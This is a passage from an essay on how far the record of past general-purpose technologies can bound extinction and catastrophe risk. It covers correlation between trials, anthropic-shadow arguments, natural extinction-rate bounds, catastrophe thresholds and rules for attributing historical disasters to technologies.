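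The risk per technology may also have risen or fallen over time, because later technologies tend to be more powerful but also better regulated. Such a change would be a problem even if the outcomes were otherwise independent.

### The effective sample size

Statisticians often deal with dependent observations by working out how many independent ones would carry as much information. If *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two technologies, the effective sample size is:

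*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The 24 technologies count as 24 trials if their outcomes are uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and as a single trial if they all have the same outcome (*r* = 1). *Power Analysis for Logistic Regression Models Fit to Clustered Data* (Gregorich, 2014) describes the usual next step, which is to put the effective sample size into the standard formulas for independent data. With *r* = 0.1, the 24 technologies count as 24/3.3, or about 7.3 trials, and the exact 95% bound rises to 34%. With *r* = 0.3, they count as about three trials, and the bound is 63%, the same as for steam, electricity and information technology alone.

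A longer list hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.1, even a million harmless technologies count as only ten trials, and the bound stays above 25%.

The beta-binomial model gives a more detailed picture. Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, use it to combine medical trials. Patients in one arm of a trial share an event rate, and that rate varies between trials according to a beta distribution, so the outcomes within an arm are correlated. Here the shared rate is the risk that humanity's common conditions give to every technology. (In the hierarchical model for different kinds of technology, by contrast, each technology had its own risk.)

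A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution produces a correlation *r* of 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). For an average risk of 10% and *r* = 0.1, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 8.1. The chance that the first technology is harmless is then 8.1/9, or 90%. If it is harmless, conditions are probably milder than average, and the chance for the next one rises to 9.1/10, or 91%. If the first 23 are all harmless, the chance for the 24th is 97%. Multiplying these chances gives a 29% chance that all 24 are harmless, compared with 8% if the trials are independent.

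| Correlation *r* | Effective trials | 95% bound from effective trials | Chance of a clean record at an average risk of 10% (beta-binomial) | 95% bound (beta-binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 11.2 | 24% | 19% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 34% | 29% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 63% | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 90% | 95% |

The two bounds differ because the effective sample size is calculated from the variance of the number of events, which does not determine the chance of seeing none. At *r* = 0.1, the record is equivalent to about 12 independent trials under the beta-binomial model, compared with seven under the simpler formula. The simpler formula is therefore a rough and somewhat pessimistic correction, but even the beta-binomial bound of 23% is about twice the 11.7% for independent trials.

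The effect of correlation also depends on how it arises. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which each outcome depends only on the one before, which is closer to a chain such as electricity, the computer and the Internet. With an average risk of 10% and a correlation of 0.1 between neighbours, the chance that the next technology is harmless rises from 90% to 91% after the first harmless one and then stays there. The chance of a clean record is 10%, barely above the 8% for independent trials. Common conditions therefore weaken the record as evidence far more than enabling chains do, even though the chains are easier to see.

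### Why the record cannot reveal the correlation

To estimate a correlation, we need outcomes that vary. If some technologies had caused extinctions and others had not, we could check whether the fatal ones came in clusters. But all 24 outcomes are zero, so the usual formula for a correlation gives zero divided by zero.

Fitting a model doesn't solve the problem. If the average risk is zero, every value of *r* fits the record perfectly. If the average risk is anything above zero, such as 10%, the best fit is *r* = 1, because a single shared escape is likelier than 24 separate ones.

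Doctors face this problem when they study rare complications. *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C* pools ten groups of patients who had a severe inflammatory illness after COVID-19, and seven of the groups had no cases of the lasting heart problem. The standard measure of variation between groups was 0%, but the review doesn't treat this as evidence that the groups were alike. The CDC, the US public health agency, withholds a proportion from publication if its actual or effective sample is smaller than 30, so the 24-item list would fall below that threshold even before any correction. When a survey finds no events, the CDC's standard, as presented by the FCSM, a US committee on statistical methods, uses the actual sample size for the confidence interval but flags the estimate for review. Using the actual sample size is a practical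 convention and doesn't show that the observations were independent.

Common conditions pose a further obstacle. Felsch and colleagues can compare several medical trials, but humanity has only one planet's history to study. Even a record with some catastrophes in it would be a single draw from the conditions that might have existed.

A forecaster therefore has to choose *r* by judgement, and it's easy to choose too high a figure. Gregorich distinguishes the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes from the correlation between the hidden, continuous quantities behind them. For technologies, the hidden quantity would be how dangerous each one is. The formulas here need the first kind of correlation, but people who call technologies "moderately correlated" probably mean the second. If hidden danger is normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3 between technologies, the correlation between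 outcomes is only about 0.13 when each technology has a 10% risk, and 0.05 when each has a 1% risk. For something as rare as extinction, an *r* of 0.05 to 0.1 is therefore easier to defend than 0.3.

Salako and Zhao show that even a small doubt about independence can undermine the confidence gained from a long run of successful tests. In their example, assessors testing a nuclear power station's safety system give a 5% chance to the tests being positively correlated. At first, each failure-free test raises their confidence almost as much as it would under independence. But in the worst case consistent with their beliefs, confidence eventually peaks and then falls towards zero, because an extremely long run without failures starts to look like a sign that the tests were too easy. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they find that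 a system with no failures can sometimes inspire less confidence than one with a few, presumably because scattered failures show that the tests could detect a fault.

These are worst cases, and 24 technologies fall far short of an extremely long run. But the worry about easy tests applies to the wheel and the printing press.

### Antidotes and dangerous combinations

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects to the assumption in Bostrom's simple urn model that draws are independent, because one invention can make another safe. It suggests that every dangerous invention may have at least one antidote. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb, for example, people might use the same cheap source of energy to travel long distances and live too far apart for bombs to kill many of them.

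This criticism of the simple urn is correct, but it applies less to Bostrom, who proposes several changes to the model in the same paper. He imagines elastic bands between the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along, and a tube-shaped urn in which some balls must come out before others. He also describes vulnerabilities as opening when a dangerous technology arrives and closing when protection becomes affordable.

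Antidotes make the urn safe only if they arrive in time. Suppose it holds ten dangerous inventions and an antidote to each, and people draw all twenty one by one in random order. The chance that every antidote comes out before its danger is 1 in 1,024. Because order matters, the essay argues for faster and broader research, so that an antidote is more likely to arrive with the danger or soon after it. That helps only if people have time to use the antidote, and faster research also makes the dangers arrive sooner.

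A calculation in the essay's appendix is hard to reconcile with its criticism. It divides past inventions into at least 2,200 groups of 100,000 and multiplies their chances of being harmless, which assumes the groups are independent. It concludes that the risk per group must have been at most about 0.03% for humanity to have been more likely than not to survive. With a correlation of just 0.01 between groups, they would be equivalent to about 96 independent trials, and the maximum risk per group would be about 0.7%.

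Dependence can also add danger, because technologies that are safe alone may be dangerous together. Bostrom's example is a technology for tracking submarines. It would hurt nobody by itself, but nuclear powers rely on hidden submarines to deter attack, and a country that could find and destroy all of a rival's submarines might be tempted to strike first.

Counting pairs shows roughly how much this could matter. The 24 technologies form 276 pairs, and a 25th would add 24 more. If the danger came from pairs of technologies, and each pair were an independent trial, Laplace's rule would put the risk from the next technology at 24/301, or 8.0%, about twice the 3.8% from counting technologies singly. The 95% bound would also double, to 23%. Many of these pairs never had a real trial, since three-masted ships had largely gone out of use by the time computers arrived, but each new technology still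 has more existing ones to combine with than the last.

Whether antidotes or combinations have mattered more is an open question, and the clean record is compatible with either answer.

### Rising power and better regulation

The effective sample size does not correct for a trend, because the formula treats all technologies as interchangeable. Suppose that the risk rises by a tenth with each new technology, which makes the 25th about ten times as dangerous as the first. The highest risk for the 25th technology that leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is about 31%. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each time, the bound is about 2.4%. With no trend, it is 11.7%.

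All three versions fit the record equally well at their own bounds, so we need other evidence to determine the direction of the trend. A single technology often becomes less dangerous over time. Bekar and colleagues report that better ships, navigation aids and maps gradually made long sea voyages safer during the 16th century. But sailors learned from shipwrecks, and an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Safer voyages are also weak evidence about whether the iron steamship was more or less dangerous to humanity than the ships it replaced.

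There is a reasonable case that danger rises from one technology to the next. A person with modern biotechnology could do much more harm than a person with a plough, despite facing far more rules. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* concedes that its bounds hold only if the risk per invention is not increasing, and calls this a suspect assumption. Bostrom considers the possibility that civilisation is getting better at handling dangerous inventions, but gives no evidence that it is. A forecaster who is unsure whether risk is rising should at least report the result if it is, because a long record of early, weak technologies can hide the increase.

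### Whether shared safety shows that civilisation is robust

The argument from common conditions can also support optimism. If the same conditions protected humanity from 24 very different technologies, perhaps civilisation is robust and those conditions will protect it from the next one too.

The beta-binomial model supports part of this. With an average risk of 10% and *r* = 0.1, the chance that the 25th technology causes extinction is 0.9/33, or 2.7%. With *r* = 0.3, it is 0.9%. A stronger correlation lowers the estimated risk from the next technology because each past harmless one is better evidence that conditions are mild.

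The 2.7% estimate is consistent with the higher bounds of 23% and 34% for *r* = 0.1, which apply to the average risk over all the conditions humanity might have faced. The 2.7% applies to another technology under the conditions humanity actually faced. The optimist's argument therefore depends on how strong the case is that the protection will carry over. If a new technology has an even chance of falling outside the conditions faced so far, where the average risk of 10% still applies, the estimate is halfway between 2.7% and 10%, or about 6.4%.

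That case depends on what the protection was. Perhaps institutions and scattered populations can withstand even very dangerous technologies, or perhaps none of the 24 could have killed everyone, however badly people managed them. Both explanations guarantee a clean record, so the record cannot favour one over the other. Someone who starts with a third of their confidence in each of these, and a third in an independent risk of 10% per technology, ends up with 48% on each of the first two and 4% on the last. They have good reason to reject the 10% risk, but they are no closer to knowing whether civilisation could survive a technology capable of ending it.

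A theory of why civilisation is robust would help more than another harmless technology. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the possible example that any technology cheap and powerful enough to destroy civilisation would also be cheap and powerful enough to make it much more resilient. The essay acknowledges that nobody has confirmed such a theory. The example is also doubtful as it stands, since building something usually takes longer than destroying it.

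### Counting related technologies once

A simple check is to group technologies that depended on one another, or that could have carried the same danger, and then count each group as one trial. One reasonable grouping, leaving out nanotechnology because its trial has barely begun, is:

| Group | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Farming | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals |
| Metals | Smelting, bronze, iron |
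| Wheel | Wheel |
| Written information | Writing, printing |
| Water power | Water wheel |
| Sail | Three-masted sailing ship |
| Steam | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship |
| Internal combustion | Internal combustion engine, motor vehicle, airplane |
| Electricity and computing | Electricity, computer, Internet |
| Production methods | Mass production, lean production |
| Biotechnology | Biotechnology |

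With 11 trials, the exact 95% bound is 24% and Laplace's rule gives 7.7%, compared with 11.7% and 3.8% for the full list. A forecaster should report both pairs of figures, since related technologies are probably somewhere between fully separate and identical. Grouping corrects only for links within a group, so it's also worth calculating the bound with *r* = 0.1 to allow for shared conditions, and with a rising risk to allow for a trend.

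Grouping the 24 technologies into 11 trials weakens the evidence against a high risk of catastrophe. If the risk were one in ten per trial, the chance of no catastrophe would be 8% over 24 trials but 31% over 11, so the grouped record is weak evidence against that risk. If the risk were one in four, the chance over 11 trials would be only 4%, so the record is still strong evidence against it. But production methods and biotechnology also rely on electricity, and merging them with it leaves nine groups. The chance then rises to 7.5%, and the record no longer rules out even a one-in-four risk at the usual 95% level.

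## Allowing for what the record could not show

The bounds and estimates so far take the 24 harmless outcomes at face value, but some outcomes could never have appeared on the list. The list leaves out technologies that people gave up early, and this omission can hide smaller disasters but not extinctions. The harder problem is that nobody could have compiled a list that included a human extinction.

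### Technologies that people gave up

Hydrogen fuel cells are not on the list because they never spread widely enough, and a technology that people abandoned as too dangerous would be missing for the same reason.

Suppose the list of 24 technologies leaves out 12 others, three of which killed a million people each before people gave them up. None of the 24 on the list killed that many. Using the list alone, Laplace's rule gives a 1/26, or 3.8%, chance that the next technology causes a disaster of that size. Using all 36 technologies, it gives 4/38, or 10.5%.

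An extinction can't go missing in this way, because a technology that killed everyone would have left nobody to abandon it. So we know none of the 12 caused an extinction, even if we don't know what they were. If each were a full trial, the exact 95% bound on extinction risk would fall from 11.7% to 8.0%. Technologies that people used only briefly are not full trials, so the real correction is smaller, but it still favours the doubter.

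The adoption requirement also means that the estimate applies only to new technologies that go on to spread across the economy. A forecaster could avoid this restriction by listing candidates when they first appear, but would miss some important ones. Bekar and colleagues say that nanotechnology and biotechnology showed their potential early, whereas the success of computers and the Internet came as a surprise.

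### When a clean record is guaranteed

To update a prior, we multiply the probability of each possible risk *p* by the chance of the observed record at that risk:

posterior ∝ prior × P(no extinctions | *p*)

For 24 independent technologies, the last term is (1 − *p*)^24. It is smaller for high risks, so the record is evidence against them.

One objection is that anyone who examines the record must be alive, and so was certain to find no extinctions. The last term would then be:

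P(no extinctions | *p*) = 1, whatever the value of *p*

Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the posterior is the same as the prior. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior would still put the risk from the next technology at 50%, instead of lowering it to 3.8%. One who starts with Beta(1, 99) would stay at 1% instead of falling to 0.8%. If the objection is right, 10,000 years of harmless technologies are no evidence either way about whether the risk is high or low.

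### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops this objection for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The anthropic shadow is the set of possible histories that nobody could observe because their events would have prevented observers from existing.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a chance *P* of happening in some past period, and humanity has a chance *Q* of surviving it. For people alive afterwards, the chance that it happened is:

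*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to 1 in 11, or 9%. Survivors who took that frequency as the true risk would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that are certain to kill everyone.

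The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković and his co-authors reply that this gives no reassurance, because nobody could have observed the alternative. The same reasoning would make the 24-item list worthless as evidence about extinction.

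In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this leaves out half the evidence. Survivors of a dangerous world would see misleadingly few catastrophes, but a dangerous world is also much less likely to have survivors. He finds that the two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose the people on a planet have survived 22 periods that included two eruptions, each with a 90% chance of killing everyone. We want to know whether the true chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

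| Evidence | Chance it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| There were only two eruptions, given that people survived | 1 in 2 | 15 to 1 |
| People survived all 22 periods | 1 in 11 | 79,000 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | About 5,000 to 1 |

The combined figure is the same as for two heads in 22 coin flips, where survival plays no part. The shadow argument uses only the first row. For extinctions, where *Q* is zero, the first row carries no information, but survival still does, and including it gives the usual (1 − *p*)^24.

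Thomas also imagines Jill, who studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she can treat the clean record as ordinary evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she knows about both planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason for this to change anyone's estimate of the eruption rate.

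*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case using Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If your survival were not evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But people who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while people who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. A commenter replied that survivors should use only probabilities conditional on survival, but later withdrew the argument. The roulette example seems decisive to me as a guide to action, because anyone who ignored their own survival could choose the wrong gun.

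### What each side has to assume

The dispute is about how to reason from self-locating evidence, meaning knowledge of who, where or when you are. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) describe the two standard rules in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from a group of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses that make your existence more likely, which tend to be those with more observers.

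To compare them, imagine a great many planets like Earth. Each acquires one general-purpose technology after another until one kills everyone, and the same number of people live in each interval between technologies. The share of all these people who live after exactly 24 technologies is *p*(1 − *p*)^24. With a uniform prior, the rules give:

| Assumption | Chance of the evidence is proportional to | Estimate for the next technology |
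|---|---|---|
| Your existence was certain, whatever the risk | 1 | 50% |
| Self-sampling, from people with exactly 24 technologies | 1 | 50% |
| Self-sampling, from everyone who ever lives | *p*(1 − *p*)^24 | 7.4% |
| Self-indication | (1 − *p*)^24 | 3.8% |

The shadow argument therefore depends on one of the first two assumptions. The roulette example counts against treating existence as certain. Sampling only from people at the same point in history is also hard to justify, because a historian in 1860 could have made the same kind of list and counted 14 harmless technologies. If the risk were high, most historians on these planets would have short lists. The Forum essay also notes that Bostrom himself, in *Anthropic Bias*, distrusts conclusions that depend heavily on which observers one includes.

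The 7.4% comes from a different effect, the doomsday argument, which holds that we would be unlikely to find ourselves so early in history if humanity had a long future. Brewer and his co-authors develop a rule, which the statistician Radford Neal mentioned briefly in 2006, that multiplies the chance that you exist by the chance of being picked from all observers. The rule also gives 7.4% in this toy model. They argue that the choice of observer group doesn't affect the substantive conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question.

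The self-indication assumption avoids the doomsday argument, but it strongly favours theories on which more people exist, for that reason alone. Thomas needs neither rule. He assumes that people who know the ordinary facts about their situation should match their beliefs to the known chances, and that being Jack and being Jill are equally likely whatever the eruption rate. An unsure forecaster can keep 3.8% as the main estimate and report 7.4% alongside it.

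### Surviving for 200,000 years

Humanity's survival as a species is a much longer clean record than the list. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). They looked for rates at which survival so far would have been very unlikely, compared with a rate of 1 in 100 million:

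| Start of the record | Years survived | Rate at which survival is a tenth as likely | Rate at which it is a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The first members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Based on the shortest record, which covers 200,000 years, the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000.

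Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether observer selection could have made the record deceptively long. Early humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing or science, in which case only long-lived species could study their own past. The researchers modelled this delay in four ways: as a single chance event, an event that becomes more likely over time, a series of chance steps, and a fixed waiting period.

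With a single chance event, the correction was small. Even if the event was extremely unlikely, the bound of 1 in 14,000 rose only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because observers in a dangerous world have to emerge quickly or not at all. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that produced scientists would usually do so within a similar time, and those scientists would find a short record. So a record of 200,000 years is still evidence against a high rate.

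The bound fails only if early observers were practically impossible. If a species always needed 200,000 years to produce scientists, for example, every species that produced them would have a record at least that long, however high the risk. The paper calls this implausible because human development varied so much. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some communities in Africa had them more than 100,000 years earlier.

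Thomas thinks even the small correction is a mistake. In the models, the existence of human observers is a given, and only the length of the record counts as evidence about the rate. But humans had to survive to become observers, so their becoming observers is also evidence of a low rate. When he includes that evidence, he gets the original bounds back. The two papers use different methods, but the record is informative under both.

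Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also checked the bounds against evidence that human survival is unlikely to have biased. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below 1 in 14,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. One estimate puts large supervolcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which is close to the bound. But most species of great ape show no population collapse around the time of the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, so such eruptions probably don't threaten extinction often enough to matter here.

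### Why the natural bound does not cover technology

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century, can't be used as a limit on the risk from technology, because the calculation works only for dangers that stayed constant or declined over the whole 200,000 years. For almost all of that time, people had none of the technologies on the list. Forty years of the Internet give a 95% bound of 3/40, or 7.5% a year, which is 5,000 times weaker than the bound from 200,000 years.

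Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think technological risks are probably higher than natural ones, but admit this is more speculative. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound.

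The natural bound is still useful when technology makes an old danger worse. Someone who claims that natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have raised that risk at least 14-fold. They can then name a cause for an increase that large, such as air travel.

### Using disasters that leave survivors

Forecasters can avoid much of the dispute by looking at events that people would have lived to record. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a type of disaster, the formula in *Anthropic Shadow* implies that survivors will underestimate its frequency by a factor of at most 1.11.

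Suppose someone claims that each new technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction and another 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity without causing extinction. Given that humanity survived, each technology had a one-in-nine chance of causing the smaller disaster, and the chance that none of the 24 did so is about 6%. A record free of such disasters would therefore be evidence against the claim, even for someone who fully accepts the shadow argument. To draw a conclusion about extinction alone, the forecaster also needs a reason to think that the two risks rise and fall together.

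Astronomers have more data. Asteroids at least 1 km wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km wide about once every 6 million, so they can estimate how quickly impacts become rarer with size. Ćirković and his co-authors suggest extrapolating from smaller impacts and comparing the results with craters on other bodies in the solar system, although they say it is unclear where to start the extrapolation. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, instead uses the date of the Earth's formation. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.

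Technologies have no such scale of sizes, and there is no second civilisation to compare with ours. A forecaster can still record near misses and disasters at several levels of severity, and check whether a claimed extinction risk fits how often they occurred. The search has to include abandoned technologies, because the 24-item list is most likely to leave out the disasters involving them.

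## Setting the threshold for a catastrophe

A forecaster who counts only human extinction doesn't have to decide which technology was to blame, because it has never happened. Counting smaller disasters requires a catastrophe threshold and an attribution rule, the stated test for whether a disaster counts against a technology. These two choices can move the estimate for the next technology from 3.8% to more than 25%, even with the same 24 technologies and the same formula.

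### Thresholds in use

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, deliberately leave the threshold vague. They count an event that kills 10 million people or does 10 trillion dollars of damage as a global catastrophe, exclude one that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage, and see no need to settle the cases in between. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, restates the higher figures as a rough minimum, although a disaster that kills a million people could qualify under Bostrom and Ćirković's wording.

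Other thresholds are set as a share of the population, such as the deaths of 1% of humanity within a decade. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10%, but the foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* says that a precise cut-off may not be possible or meaningful. Some forecasters also use 10% but require the deaths to occur within five years.

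Extinction is the highest threshold, and where it lies depends on how many survivors humanity would need to recover. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) assumes that 100 survivors living close together would be enough.

The same threshold can mean very different numbers of deaths at different dates:

| Threshold | 1500 (500 million people) | 1918 (1.86 billion) | Today (about 8.3 billion) |
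|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 10 million (2% of humanity) | 10 million (0.5%) | 10 million (0.1%) |
| 1% of humanity | 5 million | 19 million | 83 million |
| 10% of humanity | 50 million | 186 million | 830 million |
| Extinction | Nearly 500 million | Nearly 1.86 billion | Nearly 8.3 billion |

In 1500, 10 million deaths was a stricter threshold than 1% of humanity. The two were equal in the early 19th century, when the world had a billion people, and 1% is now more than 80 million deaths. A famine in India's Deccan region in 1630–32 killed about 7 million people, which met the 1% threshold but not the absolute one. The famine of China's Great Leap Forward is on Bostrom and Ćirković's list of past catastrophes, but a count of disasters that killed at least 1% of humanity leaves it out.

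A share of the population is the better measure for studying extinction, because what matters is how many people are left. The number of deaths is better for comparing suffering, since a death is as bad in a large world as in a small one. A dollar threshold needs regular adjustment for inflation and growth, or ordinary recessions will eventually reach it.

Time limits matter most for slow harms. No single road crash is a catastrophe, but motor vehicle crashes kill more than a million people a year, which adds up to more than 10 million deaths every decade.

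### Steinhardt's count of historical catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt used the 1% threshold to estimate how often catastrophes happen. He took Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each event's deaths by the world population when it began. He left out genocides because they often coincided with wars whose death tolls already included them. He also considered lists of technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller.

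This gave him 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, although he counted the Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China twice, once as a war and once as a famine. Seventeen of the 85 killed at least 1% in less than a decade, and he calls these strict catastrophes. Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. The table in Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists these 11 as six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars.

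The count is sensitive to the exact threshold. Eight of the 11 killed between 1.1% and 1.4% of humanity, so raising the threshold to 1.5% would leave only three. The death tolls are also uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates for the 1918 influenza that range from 17.4 million to 100 million, and the lowest falls below the 1% threshold, which was about 19 million deaths that year.

Steinhardt estimates that catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity occur at a rate of about 0.2% a year. None of the 11 events since 1500 was that large, and the worst, the Second World War, killed 3.1%. He got the 0.2% by fitting a curve to the larger catastrophes. On that curve, an event ten times as severe is a tenth as frequent. The full list has two events above 10%, the Plague of Justinian in the 6th century and the Black Death in the 14th. Two events in about 2,000 years is 0.1% a year, so his figure is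 reasonable but may be somewhat high.

A five-year limit might remove one of those two, the Plague of Justinian. If people died at an even rate throughout each epidemic, it killed only 9% of humanity in five years, while the Black Death killed 19%.

Steinhardt suspects that historians recorded recent disasters more fully than older ones, because even famines seem to become more common in the 1500s and the 1900s. Two statistical tests found no clear evidence that the rate changed between 1500 and 1900. No event has reached the 1% threshold since 1945, but a constant rate of 2% a year would produce a gap that long about one time in five. Better food production and storage have plausibly made famines permanently rarer, but Steinhardt is less confident that the decline in major wars will last.

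### When a disaster counts against a technology

Steinhardt claims that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe in his sense. Elsewhere in the post he says, more cautiously, that technology does not seem to be "a direct culprit" in most human catastrophes. Since his list of catastrophes includes both world wars, the stronger claim is true only on a narrow reading of "caused".

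He reads "driver" more broadly when he discusses climate. He calls climate change a driver of the Black Death because it sent rodents into populated areas and led to famines that weakened people before the disease arrived. By that standard, a technology that helped armies fight for longer would also be a driver of a war. Bostrom and Ćirković make a similar point about earthquakes, which are natural but do most of their damage because of where and how people build.

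At least three attribution rules are defensible:

- **Direct cause:** the technology itself killed the victims, through its operation, an accident or its use as a weapon.
- **Necessary condition:** the disaster would not have happened without the technology.
- **Aggravation:** the technology made the disaster larger.

The railway's part in the First World War shows how much they differ:

| Rule | Question | Answer |
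|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Did trains kill the victims? | No, apart from accidents |
| Necessary condition | Would the war have happened without railways? | Debatable |
| Aggravation | Did railways make the war deadlier? | Almost certainly, because trains kept huge armies supplied for years |

The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that the great powers' railway timetables for mobilisation helped push them into war in 1914. But European states had fought long wars before railways existed, and they might have fought this one without them.

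The necessary-condition rule is too broad for general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues require them to have no close substitutes, so much of modern life, including its disasters, would be impossible without each one. For example, no army of millions could exist without farming, so the rule would attribute both world wars to the domestication of plants. This makes it of little use for judging a new technology.

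Aggravation is a more sensible test, but it needs a minimum, since almost every technology makes some disaster slightly worse. One solution is to count a technology only if the deaths it added would pass the threshold by themselves. The First World War killed about 20 million people, and 1% of humanity in 1914 was about 18 million. To count at the 1% threshold, the railway would need to have added nine-tenths of the deaths, which is hard to believe, but at a threshold of 10 million deaths it would need to have added only half, which is more plausible.

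Even the direct-cause rule has borderline cases. Soldiers in both world wars died from steel bullets and shells, and iron is on the 24-item list. Steinhardt's claim holds if we blame the gun rather than the metal, which seems right to me. But the count then leaves out the most lethal inventions, because they are too specialised to be on the list.

A forecaster should also decide whether to subtract the lives a technology saved from the deaths it added. Counting only the deaths makes the technology look more dangerous than it was. Railways, for example, carried soldiers to the front but could also carry grain to places suffering from famine.

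### What each attribution does to the estimate

Suppose a forecaster attributes a catastrophe to *k* of the 24 technologies. Laplace's rule then gives (*k* + 1)/26 as the chance that the next technology will cause one. The bounds are the highest risks at which *k* or fewer catastrophes would have at least a 5% chance:

| Technologies with a catastrophe (*k*) | Laplace's rule | Exact 95% upper bound |
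|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 18.3% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 29.2% |
| 6 | 26.9% | 43.5% |

Each additional catastrophe attributed to a technology raises the estimate by 3.8 percentage points, so one borderline decision can double the estimate for a record with no catastrophes. A broad rule for attribution would mostly add wars fought with iron, railways and airplanes, and environmental damage such as pollution from engines and power stations.

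Broad rules also make it easy to count one disaster several times. A forecaster who blames the railway, the internal combustion engine and the airplane for the world wars has *k* = 3. Adding iron, mass production and the iron steamship raises *k* to six, although there were only two wars. Laplace's rule treats these as six independent failures, so the 26.9% is too high unless each technology added enough deaths by itself to count as a catastrophe. Assigning each disaster only to the technology that contributed most would prevent this multiple counting.

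The prior matters less once the record contains some catastrophes. With no catastrophes, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give estimates that differ almost twofold, but with six they give 26.9% and 26.0%. A lower threshold therefore makes the estimate depend less on the prior, but the estimate is then for a less severe outcome. The 26.9% figure is the chance of a disaster that kills 1% of humanity, not the chance of extinction, so it has to be quoted with its threshold.

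At the extinction threshold, *k* is zero under all three rules, so the doubter can ignore the dispute about attribution as long as the argument is only about extinction.

### From lesser disasters to extinction

Smaller disasters are common enough to count, so a forecaster can try to estimate the chance of an enormous one from how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Disaster sizes tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events are vastly larger than the rest. If we add up the share of humanity killed in each of the 17 strict catastrophes in Steinhardt's list, the two largest account for over 60% of the total. Pasquale Cirillo, Nassim Taleb and Aaron Clauset have all used such distributions to study wars.

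The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a power law, in which the chance that a disaster's severity *S* exceeds some level *s* is:

*P*(*S* > *s*) = *Cs*^(−*α*)

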